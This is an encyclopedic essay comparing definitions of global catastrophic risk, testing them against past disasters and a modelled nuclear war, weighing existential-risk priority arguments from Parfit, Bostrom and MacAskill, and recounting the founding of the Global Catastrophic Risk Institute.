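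He developed the idea with Itsuki Handoh, a researcher in Kyoto who studied human effects on the environment. *Integrating the planetary boundaries and global catastrophic risk paradigms* (Baum and Handoh, 2014) starts from planetary boundaries, which are limits that scientists propose for human pressure on the Earth. Each is set at a safe distance from the point where some natural system might change abruptly. *Planetary Boundaries and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Baum, 2014), a short account for general readers, gives the example of keeping carbon dioxide at 350 parts per million so that ice sheets don't collapse. No such limit guarantees safety, because nobody knows exactly where the dangerous point lies. Baum and Handoh therefore proposed that governments first decide what probability of crossing that point they would accept, and then calculate the limit from that probability.

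They also added a boundary for human systems, so that an analyst can assess catastrophes for nature and for humanity separately. Their example is phosphorus from fertilizer, which washes into rivers and seas and lowers the oxygen in the water. In the worst case, most life in the oceans would die. That would be a catastrophe for nature, but civilization might manage without seafood. Baum adds that such an event probably can't happen for thousands of years.

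Unlike the 10 per cent mark, which somebody chose, the point at which civilization would fail is a fact about the world that nobody knows. It may also move, because a world with large food stores could probably absorb a worse shock than one without them. In a paper on asteroids, *Uncertain human consequences in asteroid risk analysis and the global catastrophe threshold* (2018), Baum argues that analysts should consider a wide range of human consequences because they lack robust data.

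Baum's definitions also differ on whether the harm must last. In 2014 he and Handoh described the field as concerned with the permanent collapse of civilization, and in 2015 he still wrote of major permanent harm. The 2019 wording requires only a collapse. A collapse after which people rebuilt civilization within two centuries would therefore be a global catastrophe by the 2019 wording but not by the earlier ones.

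The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wrote a definition for biological dangers alone, which Monica Schoch-Spana and colleagues set out in *On Defining Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* (2017). It covers natural outbreaks, deliberate attacks and laboratory escapes that could lead to a sudden, widespread disaster beyond the combined power of governments and companies to control. Left unchecked, such a disaster would cause great suffering and do lasting damage to governments, economies, international relations or security. The definition sets no minimum death toll. Because it depends on whether the disaster can be controlled, the same germ could pose a global catastrophic risk in a world without vaccines but a lesser risk in one that can make them in weeks.

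Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, has used the term for risks that could be "globally destabilising enough to permanently worsen humanity's future or lead to human extinction", which is close to the definition of existential risk. In an earlier version, the mild end of the range was a dramatic slowdown in the improvement of living standards. Under either version, a pandemic that killed a billion people would not qualify if humanity later returned to the course it would otherwise have taken, while a smaller disaster that left the world permanently worse governed would.

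In 2018, Shahar Avin and colleagues, mostly at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, published a scheme that classifies scenarios by how they would unfold. Beard and Hobson reprint it in their anthology. For each scenario, the researcher identifies which critical systems it would damage, how the damage would spread around the world, and why people would fail to prevent or limit it. An engineered virus, for example, would attack the human body and travel with airline passengers, and it might escape because a laboratory had ignored its own safety rules. The outcome they have in mind, as Baum quotes them, is a "significant reduction in humanity's ability to survive in its current form".

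This scheme works better for finding weaknesses that several hazards share than for deciding which events are global catastrophes. It sets no threshold for a "significant" reduction, so two researchers could describe a scenario identically and still disagree about whether it is one.

Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, combine the two approaches. They define global catastrophic risk as the risk of a catastrophic worldwide loss of life and well-being, with the death of 10 per cent of humanity as a rough guide to scale. Most of their paper is about how a disaster could grow that large. It starts when a hazard meets vulnerabilities in the world's economy and institutions, and amplification makes the result much worse than the direct impact. They also describe latent risk, which lies dormant in normal times and becomes active when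 conditions change, for instance after an earlier catastrophe.

In March 2021 a single container ship ran aground and blocked the Suez Canal, costing billions of dollars in lost trade. Arnscheidt and colleagues use this as a small example of amplification. They also borrow a thought experiment about 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. They think trade and travel have tied countries together in a similar way. They say large failures are also more likely because the world now relies on fewer staple crops and suppliers, and because most people now depend on technologies such as industrial fertilizer to stay alive.

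They concede that all three trends have large benefits and help societies cope with small shocks. They give only indirect evidence that the danger of a very large failure is growing. For example, the number of airline passengers rose from 2 billion a year in 2000 to 4 billion in 2019. This makes it easier for a disease to spread, but it doesn't show how much more likely a catastrophe has become.

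They define global societal collapse more concretely than most, as a rapid change to a state in which the world's economy and institutions can no longer provide for the material subsistence of the majority of humans, which today means more than 4.1 billion people. A disaster could therefore kill a quarter of humanity without causing collapse, if the survivors could still feed themselves.

### Five test cases

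Four past disasters and one possible war show where the definitions disagree. Some of the death tolls are very uncertain.

The Black Death is usually estimated to have killed a quarter to a half of Europe's people, or 20 to 40 million if Europe had about 80 million inhabitants. The historian Ole Benedictow estimates about 50 million. The world then had roughly 400 million people, so Europe's losses alone were between 5 and 12 per cent of humanity. The plague also killed many people in Asia and North Africa.

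In 2002, Niall Johnson and Juergen Mueller estimated that the 1918 influenza killed about 50 million people, and perhaps as many as 100 million. In 2018, Peter Spreeuwenberg and colleagues estimated about 17 million. For the Second World War, the National WWII Museum gives 15 million battle deaths and 45 million civilian deaths, and some other estimates of the total exceed 70 million. In 2022, the World Health Organization estimated that COVID-19 had directly or indirectly caused 14.9 million deaths in 2020 and 2021.

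The figures for a regional nuclear war come from a model that Lili Xia and colleagues published in *Nature Food* in 2022. In their smallest war between India and Pakistan, 100 bombs kill 27 million people directly. Soot in the upper atmosphere then cools the world and damages harvests, and another 255 million people starve. In a larger war between them, 250 bombs, each more powerful than those in the smaller war, kill 127 million people directly, and about 2.1 billion starve. Both results assume that countries stop trading food.

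| Disaster | Deaths and share of humanity | Over 10 million deaths | Over 10% killed | 25% killed and critical systems disrupted | Civilization collapses worldwide | Biological disaster beyond collective control | Humanity's future permanently worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death | 20–50 million in Europe alone (5–12%) | Yes | Borderline | Probably not | No | Yes | No clear sign |
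| 1918 influenza | 17–100 million (1–6%) | Yes | No | No | No | Probably | No clear sign |
| Second World War | 60 million or more (about 3%) | Yes | No | No | No | Does not apply | Disputable |
| COVID-19 | 15 million by the end of 2021 (0.2%) | Yes | No | No | No | Disputable | No clear sign |
| Regional nuclear war and famine | 280 million to 2.2 billion (3–27%) | Yes | Only a larger war | Only the larger war modelled | Unknown | Does not apply | Unknown |

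The widest gap between the thresholds is between 10 million deaths and 10 per cent of humanity. COVID-19 easily meets the first, but it would have had to kill about 55 times as many people to reach 830 million. The Second World War killed about a quarter of the share required. Two people may agree about every fact, yet one may say that the world has "about one global catastrophe in a generation" and the other that it has had one or none in a thousand years, because they use different definitions.

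The Black Death is the one past case that might reach 10 per cent, depending on whose estimate is right and how much time the definition allows. The plague took about six years to cross Europe, so a five-year limit might exclude it even on the high estimate. The case also shows why authors prefer shares of the population to absolute numbers. Fifty million deaths would be 0.6 per cent of humanity today, but in the fourteenth century they emptied whole regions.

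The influenza pandemic killed at most 6 per cent of the world's population but infected about a third. If a severe bout of influenza counts as serious harm, which the foundation's wording leaves unclear, the pandemic may well meet the test of "kill or seriously harm" more than 10 per cent.

None of the past disasters reaches the global catastrophe threshold. Baum intends this, since he describes global catastrophes as more severe than anything in recent history, and Kemp and colleagues chose 25 per cent because a loss that large would be unprecedented. Researchers who use such definitions therefore have no past examples to study.

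The Johns Hopkins definition separates COVID-19 from the Black Death on a different basis, which is whether people could control the disease. Nobody in the fourteenth century could do much to stop the plague. In 2020 governments failed to stop the virus from spreading, but companies produced effective vaccines within a year. Whether that amounts to control is a matter of judgement.

It is hard to judge, even long afterwards, whether a disaster permanently worsened the future. The Second World War led to the invention of nuclear weapons, which may have raised the chance of a later catastrophe, and also to the creation of the United Nations. Nobody knows what would have happened without the war.

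The nuclear war matters most for policy because it has not happened yet. It falls below the 10 per cent line or above the 25 per cent line, depending on the number and power of the bombs. Famine causes more than nine in ten of the deaths in Xia and colleagues' model, so the war is a clear case of amplification, and people could change the outcome afterwards by keeping trade going or sharing out stored food.

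The table classifies events, not risks. COVID-19 was not a global catastrophe by the 10 per cent standard, but pandemics are still a global catastrophic risk by that standard if a future one could kill 830 million people.

### Climate change

Rockström and colleagues include climate change among the five major risks in the Global Challenges Foundation's latest survey, along with biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making and near-Earth asteroids. Other authors accept that warming kills people but doubt that it could plausibly end civilization or kill a tenth of humanity. Nobody knows whether it could.

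Baum argues in his 2024 paper that this uncertainty is itself a reason to classify climate change as a global catastrophic risk. He notes that every definition sets a minimum severity, S_T. A possible event X with severity S(X) is a global catastrophic risk if there is some probability that S(X) > S_T. The more uncertain the severity, the wider the range of possible values, and the more likely it is that some of them exceed the threshold.

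A made-up example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the threshold is 830 million deaths and the best estimate for some process is 400 million. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 million, the chance of passing the threshold is about 1 in 120,000. If the standard deviation is 200 million, the chance is about 1 in 63. A government might reasonably ignore the first risk but not the second, even though the best estimate is the same.

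In some common probability distributions, including the bell curve, severity has no upper limit, so every hazard has at least a minute chance of passing the threshold. Baum therefore adds a minimum probability, P_min, below which he calls the risk trivial. He concludes that a hazard should count as a nontrivial global catastrophic risk until research shows that its chance of passing the threshold is negligible. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to exclude climate change from the category.

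He concedes that the argument describes only a tendency. The additional uncertainty might lie entirely at the mild end, which wouldn't make a catastrophe more likely. A wider spread also makes catastrophe less likely if the best estimate is already above the threshold.

For climate change, though, much of the uncertainty does lie at the harmful end. Kemp and colleagues reported in 2022 that policies at the time would lead to warming of between 2.1°C and 3.9°C by 2100. They cited an estimate by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that a doubling of carbon dioxide would most probably warm the world by about 3°C, with an 18 per cent chance of more than 4.5°C. Harm may also rise much faster than temperature. In the four regions that grow the most maize, the yearly chance of losing more than a tenth of the crop rises from 7 per cent at 2°C of warming to 86 per cent at 4°C. This evidence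 makes it reasonable to expect a long tail of bad outcomes, though it doesn't show that hundreds of millions of people would die.

Baum thinks two other works define catastrophe too narrowly. He takes Ord to mean in *The Precipice* that an event is an existential catastrophe only if it destroys humanity's potential in every possible future, so that even the faintest hope of recovery would disqualify it. In *Assessing Climate Change's Contribution to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Beard, Holt and colleagues (2021) wrote that a change presents a credible risk of global catastrophe only if it is too profound for people to adapt to, too rapid for adaptation to be feasible, or too complex for people to coordinate well enough, or if it works against their efforts to adapt. Baum objects that under the first three conditions a tiny chance of successful adaptation would be enough to exclude a hazard,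 and he finds the fourth ambiguous.

Baum's main example is extreme heat. Ord considered warming of 20°C, far beyond what anyone expects this century, and noted that people could still survive on some coasts and at high altitudes. He called the scenario a tragedy but found it hard to see how any realistic level of heat stress could threaten humanity's potential. Baum accepts that people might survive in such places, or indoors with air conditioning, but this doesn't show that civilization would survive. The places with bearable temperatures might have poor soil or too little rain for farming, and people might fail to save themselves even if they had the means.

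Baum also compares climate change with nuclear winter, because Beard, Holt and colleagues had written that nuclear winter, unlike climate change, has a clear and credible mechanism for causing a global catastrophe. He points out that the early case for nuclear winter was weaker than its reputation suggests. The 1983 model treated the atmosphere as a single column and produced cooling of up to 35°C, while later three-dimensional models produced about 10°C. Sagan based his claim about ruined harvests on a private communication with two people. People could also survive even severe cold with heating, stored food and crops that need no sunlight.

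Baum considers the two dangers alike. Both have an obvious way to kill enormous numbers of people in their extreme forms, but in their moderate forms they would need a chain of further events to do so, such as famine that leads to war or epidemics. If researchers accept nuclear winter as a global catastrophic risk despite these gaps, they should accept climate change too. This is a good argument for consistency, but it equally supports being more sceptical about nuclear winter.

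Part of Baum's criticism rests on a misreading, because Ord's definition allows for a remote chance of recovery. Baum also treats Ord's standard for an existential catastrophe as a standard for the risk of one. Ord could be quite unsure whether warming would lead to catastrophe and still call it an existential risk, and he did. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change in the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000, the same as for nuclear war. Similarly, "unfeasible" in ordinary English doesn't mean strictly impossible. The remaining disagreement is factual, and Baum may well be right that Ord gave too little weight to failed harvests and broken supply chains.

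Kemp (2023) offers a better reply to Baum, arguing in a chapter of *The Era of Global Risk* that it isn't sensible to ask whether climate change is an existential threat. *Climate Endgame* instead uses the term "global catastrophic threat" for a plausible and significant contributor to global catastrophic risk. Climate change could qualify by making wars or epidemics more likely, or by leaving societies less able to recover from another disaster, even if heat and storms alone never killed a tenth of humanity. Arnscheidt and colleagues likewise expect the worst outcomes to come indirectly, through conflict, famine and mass displacement.

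This avoids a weakness in Baum's argument. He doesn't give a value for P_min, and an analyst would need the missing estimate to apply one. Without it, almost any large and poorly understood danger belongs in the category until somebody proves otherwise, and a government can learn very little from the label about what to do first. Baum partly agrees. He writes that two risks can equally deserve the label but differ greatly in size, and that it may be more productive to treat climate change as a factor in global catastrophic risk than as a separate risk. His argument is still a good answer to anyone who excludes climate change simply because its worst effects are uncertain.

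### How the threshold changes a forecast

A forecasting tournament that ran from June to October 2022 shows how much the choice of threshold matters in practice. Ezra Karger, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues published the results in 2023 as *Forecasting Existential Risks*. The participants were 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. They estimated the chance that a catastrophe would kill more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, at some point before 2100. They also estimated the chance of extinction by then, which the organisers defined as a fall to fewer than 5,000 people. These are the median answers:

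| Group and cause | More than 10% killed | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, all causes | 9% | 1% |
| Experts, all causes | 20% | 6% |
| Superforecasters, nuclear war | 4% | 0.07% |
| Experts, nuclear war | 8% | 0.55% |
| Superforecasters, artificial intelligence | 2.1% | 0.38% |
| Experts, artificial intelligence | 12% | 3% |

For all causes together, raising the threshold from the death of 10 per cent of humanity to extinction cut the superforecasters' estimate to a ninth and the experts' to less than a third. For nuclear war, it cut the superforecasters' estimate to less than a fiftieth. They evidently thought that a nuclear war could kill 800 million people but would almost certainly leave survivors.

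The threshold also changed the order of the risks. The superforecasters rated nuclear war as about twice as likely as artificial intelligence to kill a tenth of humanity, but they rated artificial intelligence as about five times as likely to cause extinction. A funder that trusted these forecasts would rank the two risks differently depending on which definition of global catastrophic risk it used.

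These figures are four years old, and the two groups disagreed widely. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had organised the tournament, checked the questions that had been resolved by then. Experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate, both had underestimated progress in artificial intelligence, and participants' accuracy had little relation to how worried they were about the long term. Short-term accuracy therefore gave no reason to prefer either group's estimate for 2100.

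## Whether existential risks deserve priority over other global catastrophes

A funder's choice between the superforecasters' two rankings should depend on how much worse human extinction would be than a catastrophe that kills most people but not all. The philosopher Derek Parfit made the best-known comparison in 1984, when he considered three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and one that kills everyone.

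Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people and a war that kills everyone. Today the 99 per cent war would kill about 8.2 billion people and leave 83 million. Parfit expected most people to think that the greater difference is between peace and the 99 per cent war, since killing the survivors too would add only one death in every hundred. He thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater". Civilization is only a few thousand years old and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, so killing everyone would end human history near its beginning, while the 99 per cent war might only interrupt it.

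### From Parfit's comparison to a rule for action

Parfit was comparing outcomes, which doesn't yet tell anyone what to work on. The case for putting existential risks ahead of other global catastrophic risks has four premises:

1. The future could hold an enormous amount of value, mostly in the lives of people not yet born.
2. Only a permanent loss forfeits that value. After any other catastrophe, humanity recovers and has most of the future it would have had anyway.
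3. People alive today can change the probability of a permanent loss.
4. People should choose whatever has the highest expected value, however small the probabilities involved.

Bostrom put numbers to this argument in 2013. He assumed that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that it makes no difference when a life takes place or whether the person exists yet. For his lowest estimate of what the future could hold, he supposed that a billion people could live on the Earth at any one time for a billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. He then imagined reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point, which is 1 in 100 million:

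10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸

The reduction is worth 100 million lives, a hundred times as much as saving a million people for certain.

He reached his highest estimate, at least 10⁵² lives, by assuming that most future minds will run on computers. He gave this estimate only a 1 per cent chance of being right, and calculated that reducing the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would still be worth the equivalent of 10²⁰ lives. On his own figures the answer should be 10³⁰, ten billion times more. The error does not affect his conclusion, and critics understandably distrust reasoning in which an error of that size makes no difference.

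Bostrom concluded that people acting for humanity as a whole should follow a rule he called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offered it as a rule of thumb because people have other moral aims too. It differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. The worst case always includes extinction, so following maximin would mean doing whatever is best if extinction is imminent.

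Under maxipok, a disaster from which humanity fully recovers matters only if it changes the chance of an existential catastrophe. Bostrom therefore worried that new research money might go mainly to global catastrophic risks "that involve little or no existential risk".

### People who may never exist

Some philosophers think that failing to create a happy person harms nobody. On this view, extinction is still terrible because it kills everyone alive, but the missing generations add nothing to the loss, so existential risks lose nearly all their special priority. Bostrom's reduction of 1 in 100 million in existential risk would be worth 83 lives instead of 100 million, and a war that killed 99 per cent of people would do 99 per cent of the harm of extinction.

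Most people don't seem to value the far future much either. In *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, Baum (2015) cites a survey in which people discounted lives saved a hundred years later at 8 per cent a year. At that rate, saving one person now counts as much as saving about 2,200 people a century from now. But a survey can't establish what people ought to value, and Baum accepts the argument from the far future.

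Bostrom replied that other moral views also condemn extinction. The philosopher Robert Adams thinks that people owe some loyalty to the future of humanity as a shared project, which includes science, the arts and the hope of a more just society. People may also have a duty to pass on what their ancestors left them, and extinction would frustrate many strong preferences of living people. These are good reasons to prevent extinction, but they don't justify Bostrom's multiplication, because someone can feel loyal to the human project without thinking its end a million times worse than the death of half of humanity. Bostrom concedes that how much priority existential risk deserves may vary substantially between moral theories. He also cites James Lenman, who argued that it hardly matters when humanity dies out, provided that it isn't too soon.

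Other moral views could reverse the argument. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) point out in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* that people who give most weight to suffering might consider humanity's survival bad if it greatly increased suffering.

### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

If decisions always follow expected value, even a tiny chance of a large enough benefit outweighs any certain benefit. Philosophers call this fanaticism. This reasoning would allow a government to let a million people die to fund a project with a one in a trillion chance of securing a sufficiently good future. Bostrom acknowledged in a footnote that how to treat extremely small chances was an important unresolved problem.

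One way out is to say that value has an upper limit. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, see the appeal of this. Their common-sense intuition is that if the world had a hundred billion free and very happy people, no better future would justify taking a 99.9 per cent risk of extinction to reach it. But an upper limit has odd consequences. The value of helping people today would depend on how well ancient societies and distant aliens had fared, because their welfare would affect how close the total already was to the limit. A lower limit is also much less plausible than an upper one, since ten times as many people in agony seems about ten times as bad. If goodness has a limit and badness has none, even a tiny chance of vast suffering could make humanity's survival bad in expectation.

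A simpler reply is that the probabilities aren't tiny. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that people who had studied the question typically put total existential risk this century at 10 to 20 per cent, though he said their estimates rested heavily on subjective judgement. If the risk is that high, a large international programme could plausibly reduce it by much more than 1 in 100 million. The reply is weaker for an individual donor, who can't check whether a grant lowered the risk by 1 in a million, did nothing or made matters worse. Bostrom warned that prevention efforts can backfire, for example if governments cite vague threats to justify aggression or oppressive security agencies.

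Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives also depends on humanity avoiding the catastrophe in question and then surviving every other danger for a billion years. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that such estimates are inflated. In a podcast interview, *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, he discusses two sources of the error. People confuse the risk in one period with the cumulative risk over the whole future, and they ignore the background risk from other dangers.

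The value of reducing extinction risk this century depends heavily on the risk in later centuries. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10 per cent in every century, for ever. Humanity can then expect to survive nine more centuries, rather than the ten million in Bostrom's estimate. Getting through this century is worth an expected ten centuries, including this one, or 10 billion lives at Bostrom's rate of a billion lives a century. Reducing this century's risk by 1 in 100 million is therefore worth 100 lives in expectation, compared with 100 million in Bostrom's estimate.

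Bostrom's figure requires the risk to fall almost to zero and stay there, an assumption known as the "time of perils" hypothesis. Humanity would have to keep the average risk down to 1 in 10 million per century to have even a 37 per cent chance of lasting a billion years. Bostrom gives some reasons to expect a steep fall. Once people have self-sustaining colonies in space, no disaster on a single planet can kill everyone. An advanced civilization would also have fewer dangerous technologies left to discover and would be better at foreseeing trouble. These are sensible guesses, but the size of his result depends on them much more than is apparent from his short calculation.

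### Whether the survivors would recover

Parfit's comparison also assumes that the survivors of the 99 per cent war would rebuild. Let q be the chance that they never do. Counting only the long-term future, the war destroys a fraction q of the future's expected value, and killing the last 1 per cent destroys the remaining 1 − q. Parfit's ranking therefore holds if q is less than a half. But even if q is only 0.1, a 99 per cent war would be the larger existential risk if it were more than ten times as likely as a war that killed everyone.

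In 2022, the superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity at 9 per cent and the chance of extinction at 1 per cent, which leaves about 8 percentage points for catastrophes with survivors. If one in eight of those catastrophes permanently ruined humanity's prospects, they would add about as much existential risk as extinction does. One in eight seems far too high for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, but less obviously too high for one that kills nine-tenths.

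Baum and colleagues tried to determine what would happen to the survivors of a global catastrophe. They criticized earlier authors for arguing for the prevention of extinction, or permanent collapse, without much careful study of the paths civilization might take. They considered four kinds of path, in which civilization carries on much as it is, suffers a catastrophe, changes radically through technology, or spreads into space. They doubted that civilization could carry on as it is for very long.

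Immediately after a catastrophe, survivors need food and water. If trade has stopped, subsistence farmers and hunter-gatherers, who are now among the world's poorest people, may be among the best off. People with bunkers and supplies would also have an advantage, and libraries would still hold books on how to purify water and grow crops.

The survivors then need to have enough children. Estimates of the smallest isolated population that could probably last for many generations range from 150 to 40,000, and some researchers deny any fixed minimum exists. Groups of perhaps 70 people may have first settled the Americas and Polynesia. The 83 million survivors of Parfit's war would far exceed all these figures, but only people close enough to meet can have children together. Ten thousand people scattered across the world in groups of twenty might leave no lasting population. A group just large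 enough to avoid inbreeding could also die out later from disease, fighting or a natural disaster.

Civilization's recovery from a catastrophe would almost certainly depend on agriculture. The first generations of survivors would have the best chance of restarting it, because they would remember how to farm and could still find seeds and livestock bred over thousands of years. That knowledge and those seeds would disappear with time. But the first generations might have to farm poor soil before it had time to improve, and modern farming will have used up much of the easily mined phosphorus needed for fertilizer.

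Climate could also limit survivors' chances of restarting agriculture. Humans have probably had much the same mental abilities for 250,000 to 300,000 years. That time includes three warm periods between ice ages, but people developed agriculture only in the present one, which has had an unusually stable climate. Survivors who failed to restart farming in this warm period might have to wait tens of thousands of years for another chance. Greenhouse gases may extend the present period by 30,000 to 500,000 years, though the climate would be different and possibly less favourable. Baum and colleagues stress that three warm periods are too few for a reliable conclusion.

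They find it plausible that extinction is hard to reach without a single decisive event, but they don't estimate the chance of recovery. Their graphs of when agriculture might return are only illustrations. Even a return to farming wouldn't guarantee a return to industry, since people have already used the most accessible coal and oil. It is reasonable to think that survivors would probably recover from most catastrophes, but the evidence is too weak to treat the chance that they wouldn't as negligible.

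Beckstead (2015), in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*, went further, writing that a severe enough catastrophe might change civilization's long-term path for the worse, or even lead to extinction if people responded badly. A forum post with the same title summarizes his view as a case for considering extinction risks and lesser catastrophes together, with artificial intelligence as a possible exception. On this view, the harm could last even if survivors rebuilt. They might recover their wealth within a century but live under harsher governments, or with less trust between countries, and so be less prepared for the next danger.

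Bostrom's own reasoning supports this. He wrote that if a billion lives were saved, the effect on existential risk, for better or worse, would almost certainly matter more than the lives themselves. If so, anyone who follows maxipok has to take account of a pandemic that would kill a billion people. The rule excludes lesser catastrophes only if they don't change the chance of an existential catastrophe, and few disasters that large would leave it unchanged.

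### Protection that needs no appeal to the far future

Even if the argument for priority is sound, it may seldom be needed to win support for protective measures. In his 2015 paper, Baum surveyed eight groups of risks, from pandemics to physics experiments, and looked for measures that people would support for other reasons.

Almost all the catastrophes Baum listed could happen soon, so protection against them benefits people who are already alive. The exceptions are distant events, such as the gradual warming of the Sun, and the possible results of sending messages to very remote aliens. A measure that lowered the chance of imminent extinction by 1 in 1,000 would save 8.3 million living people in expectation, without counting future people. Baum credits Richard Posner with arguing in 2004 that concern for the present generation and the next could justify some measures against extinction.

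Many measures also have benefits unrelated to catastrophe. Efficient buildings save their owners money as well as reducing emissions. The laboratories and trained staff that public health agencies need for ordinary outbreaks would also help in a catastrophic one. Stored food is useful after a regional disaster. Governments can also include protection in work they already do, which Baum calls mainstreaming. Coastal towns, for example, include flood defence in their general planning.

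He concluded that people could probably remove a large majority of the total risk without reference to the far future. He based this on a survey of examples, not a calculation, and called for quantitative research on the question.

The appeal to the far future may be needed for measures that demand large sacrifices. Baum's examples are these:

| Risk | Measure | Sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental change | A high carbon tax, or an industrial economy rebuilt without fossil fuels | Cost and inconvenience |
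| New technologies | Giving up a dangerous technology altogether | Loss of its benefits, such as cures for disease |
| War | Immediate nuclear disarmament | Possibly more small wars |
| Pandemics | A blockade of island countries at the first alert, or permanently | Loss of travel and trade |
| Natural disasters | Drilling to draw heat out of supervolcanoes, or refuges that can operate without the Earth's surface | Great expense |
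| Unknown dangers | Capsules of useful objects that return from space in the far future | Expense with no benefit for people now alive |

Some of these need less of an appeal than Baum supposed. In March 2020 New Zealand closed its border to almost all foreigners and kept most of them out for about two years to protect people living there at the time. A permanent blockade would be much harder to defend on those grounds.

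Refuges are the clearest case in which the distinction between existential risks and other global catastrophes matters. A refuge for a few thousand people would save a negligible share of the present population, so almost all its value lies in their possible descendants. A planner who follows maxipok might build the refuge, while one who counts only people now alive would spend the money on vaccines or food stores. Both planners could support food stores large enough to carry a country through a nuclear winter.

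Open Philanthropy has also published the view that even someone who fully accepts Bostrom's argument has good reason to consider shorter-term and more certain ways of doing good, because their benefits also spread into the future. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney think the standard argument for longtermism supports only a rather minimal form of it. Even if a few neglected dangers deserve much more money now, it doesn't follow that concern for the far future should decide most other choices.

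### Improving the future in other ways

Maxipok does not distinguish between outcomes that avoid existential catastrophe. In *Better Futures*, an August 2025 essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that the differences between these outcomes may matter more than survival. He puts humanity's chance of surviving this century without an existential catastrophe at more than 80 per cent, but he expects the future that follows to be less than 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one.

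If humanity has an 80 per cent chance of survival and a surviving future would achieve 10 per cent of the best possible value, the expected value of the future is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 of the best possible. Making survival certain would raise it to 0.10, while making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 0.80. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) defend the low estimate of a surviving future's value by arguing that a great future is a narrow target that even a very rich civilization could miss. The calculation shows how much improvement is possible, but not whether anyone today can bring it about.

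MacAskill and Assadi direct the point at maxipok itself. In their example, new biological weapons create a 1 per cent risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also reduce cultural diversity and increase control over citizens, making the future 5 per cent less valuable for as long as it lasted. They divide the effect of any action into two parts:

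Change in expected value = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript x marks the action, and b marks the baseline of doing nothing useful. If a future without the government is worth 100, creating it adds 0.01 × 100 = 1 by preventing extinction but subtracts 1 × 5 = 5 by making the future worse. The net loss is 4, but under maxipok, creating the government is still the right choice.

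The rule would still work well if almost all likely futures were either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible, because preventing catastrophe would then be the only way to make a large difference. Bostrom suggested that this might be roughly true, since any sufficiently good civilization might gradually approach the best one. MacAskill and Assadi doubt it, because a permanent dictator might learn what is morally best and not care, or might avoid hearing arguments that could change his mind. Different groups might also divide the resources of space, with only some of them using their share well. The total value could then fall anywhere between the extremes, depending on how much each group controlled.

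A 5 per cent loss matters on this scale only if it lasts, and most political arrangements do not last. MacAskill and Assadi reply that future artificial intelligence could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because such systems can copy themselves exactly and check the copies against the original. They also suggest that distant star systems could be so easy to defend that the first division of territory among settlers would become permanent. They consider some lasting arrangement like these at least as likely this century as extinction. No such technology has yet kept an institution in place, so their view, like the hope that existential risk will fall almost to zero, is a judgement about what may become possible.

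Part of the dispute is about the definition of existential catastrophe. Many of the mediocre futures that worry MacAskill would be cases of what Bostrom called flawed realisation, which he already counted as existential catastrophes, so maxipok already recommends trying to avoid them. Similarly, a commenter on the forum version of *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the 2026 paper, thought that most harmful arrangements with predictable and lasting effects would be existential catastrophes because they would leave a future less than 10 per cent as good. If so, the rule would still hold in most cases, though not in the world government example. The commenter offered this as an opinion and allowed for exceptions.

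MacAskill and Assadi want people to work on "grand challenges", events in which decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. They propose, for example, a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and clauses that would make major treaties lapse unless governments renewed them. Such proposals need agreement about what would make the future better, whereas people with very different values can agree to prevent extinction. Tremlett (2025), in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, suggested debating whether any attempt to raise the value of the future has equally wide moral support. Measures that postpone irreversible decisions probably come closest to having such support, because they leave people with opposed ideas of a good future free to keep arguing for them.

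## The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute: history, aims and finances

Baum's search for protective measures that people would support even if they didn't care about the far future is typical of risk analysts, who usually work for someone with a decision to make, such as a government agency or a company. Baum and Tony Barrett founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) to do the same kind of work on the largest risks.

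### How Baum and Barrett founded it

Baum studied optics, applied mathematics and electrical engineering before earning a doctorate in geography with a dissertation on how climate change assessments treat effects distant in space and time. He was already interested in studying catastrophic risks as a group. According to Baum's *Updates* (2026), a dated log on his website, he was in Oxford for a conference on global catastrophic risks in July 2008, and that October he published a newspaper article calling for "integrative assessment" of such risks.

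In December 2010 Baum helped organise sessions on global catastrophic risk at the annual meeting of the Society for Risk Analysis. He recalls in *Tony Barrett Moves to Senior Advisor* that the idea for the institute came from a conversation with Barrett at that meeting. Afterwards Baum wrote that he wanted a broad discussion among academics, government agencies, charities and companies. He and Barrett launched the institute in 2011, and Baum described its purposes as research, education and professional networking.

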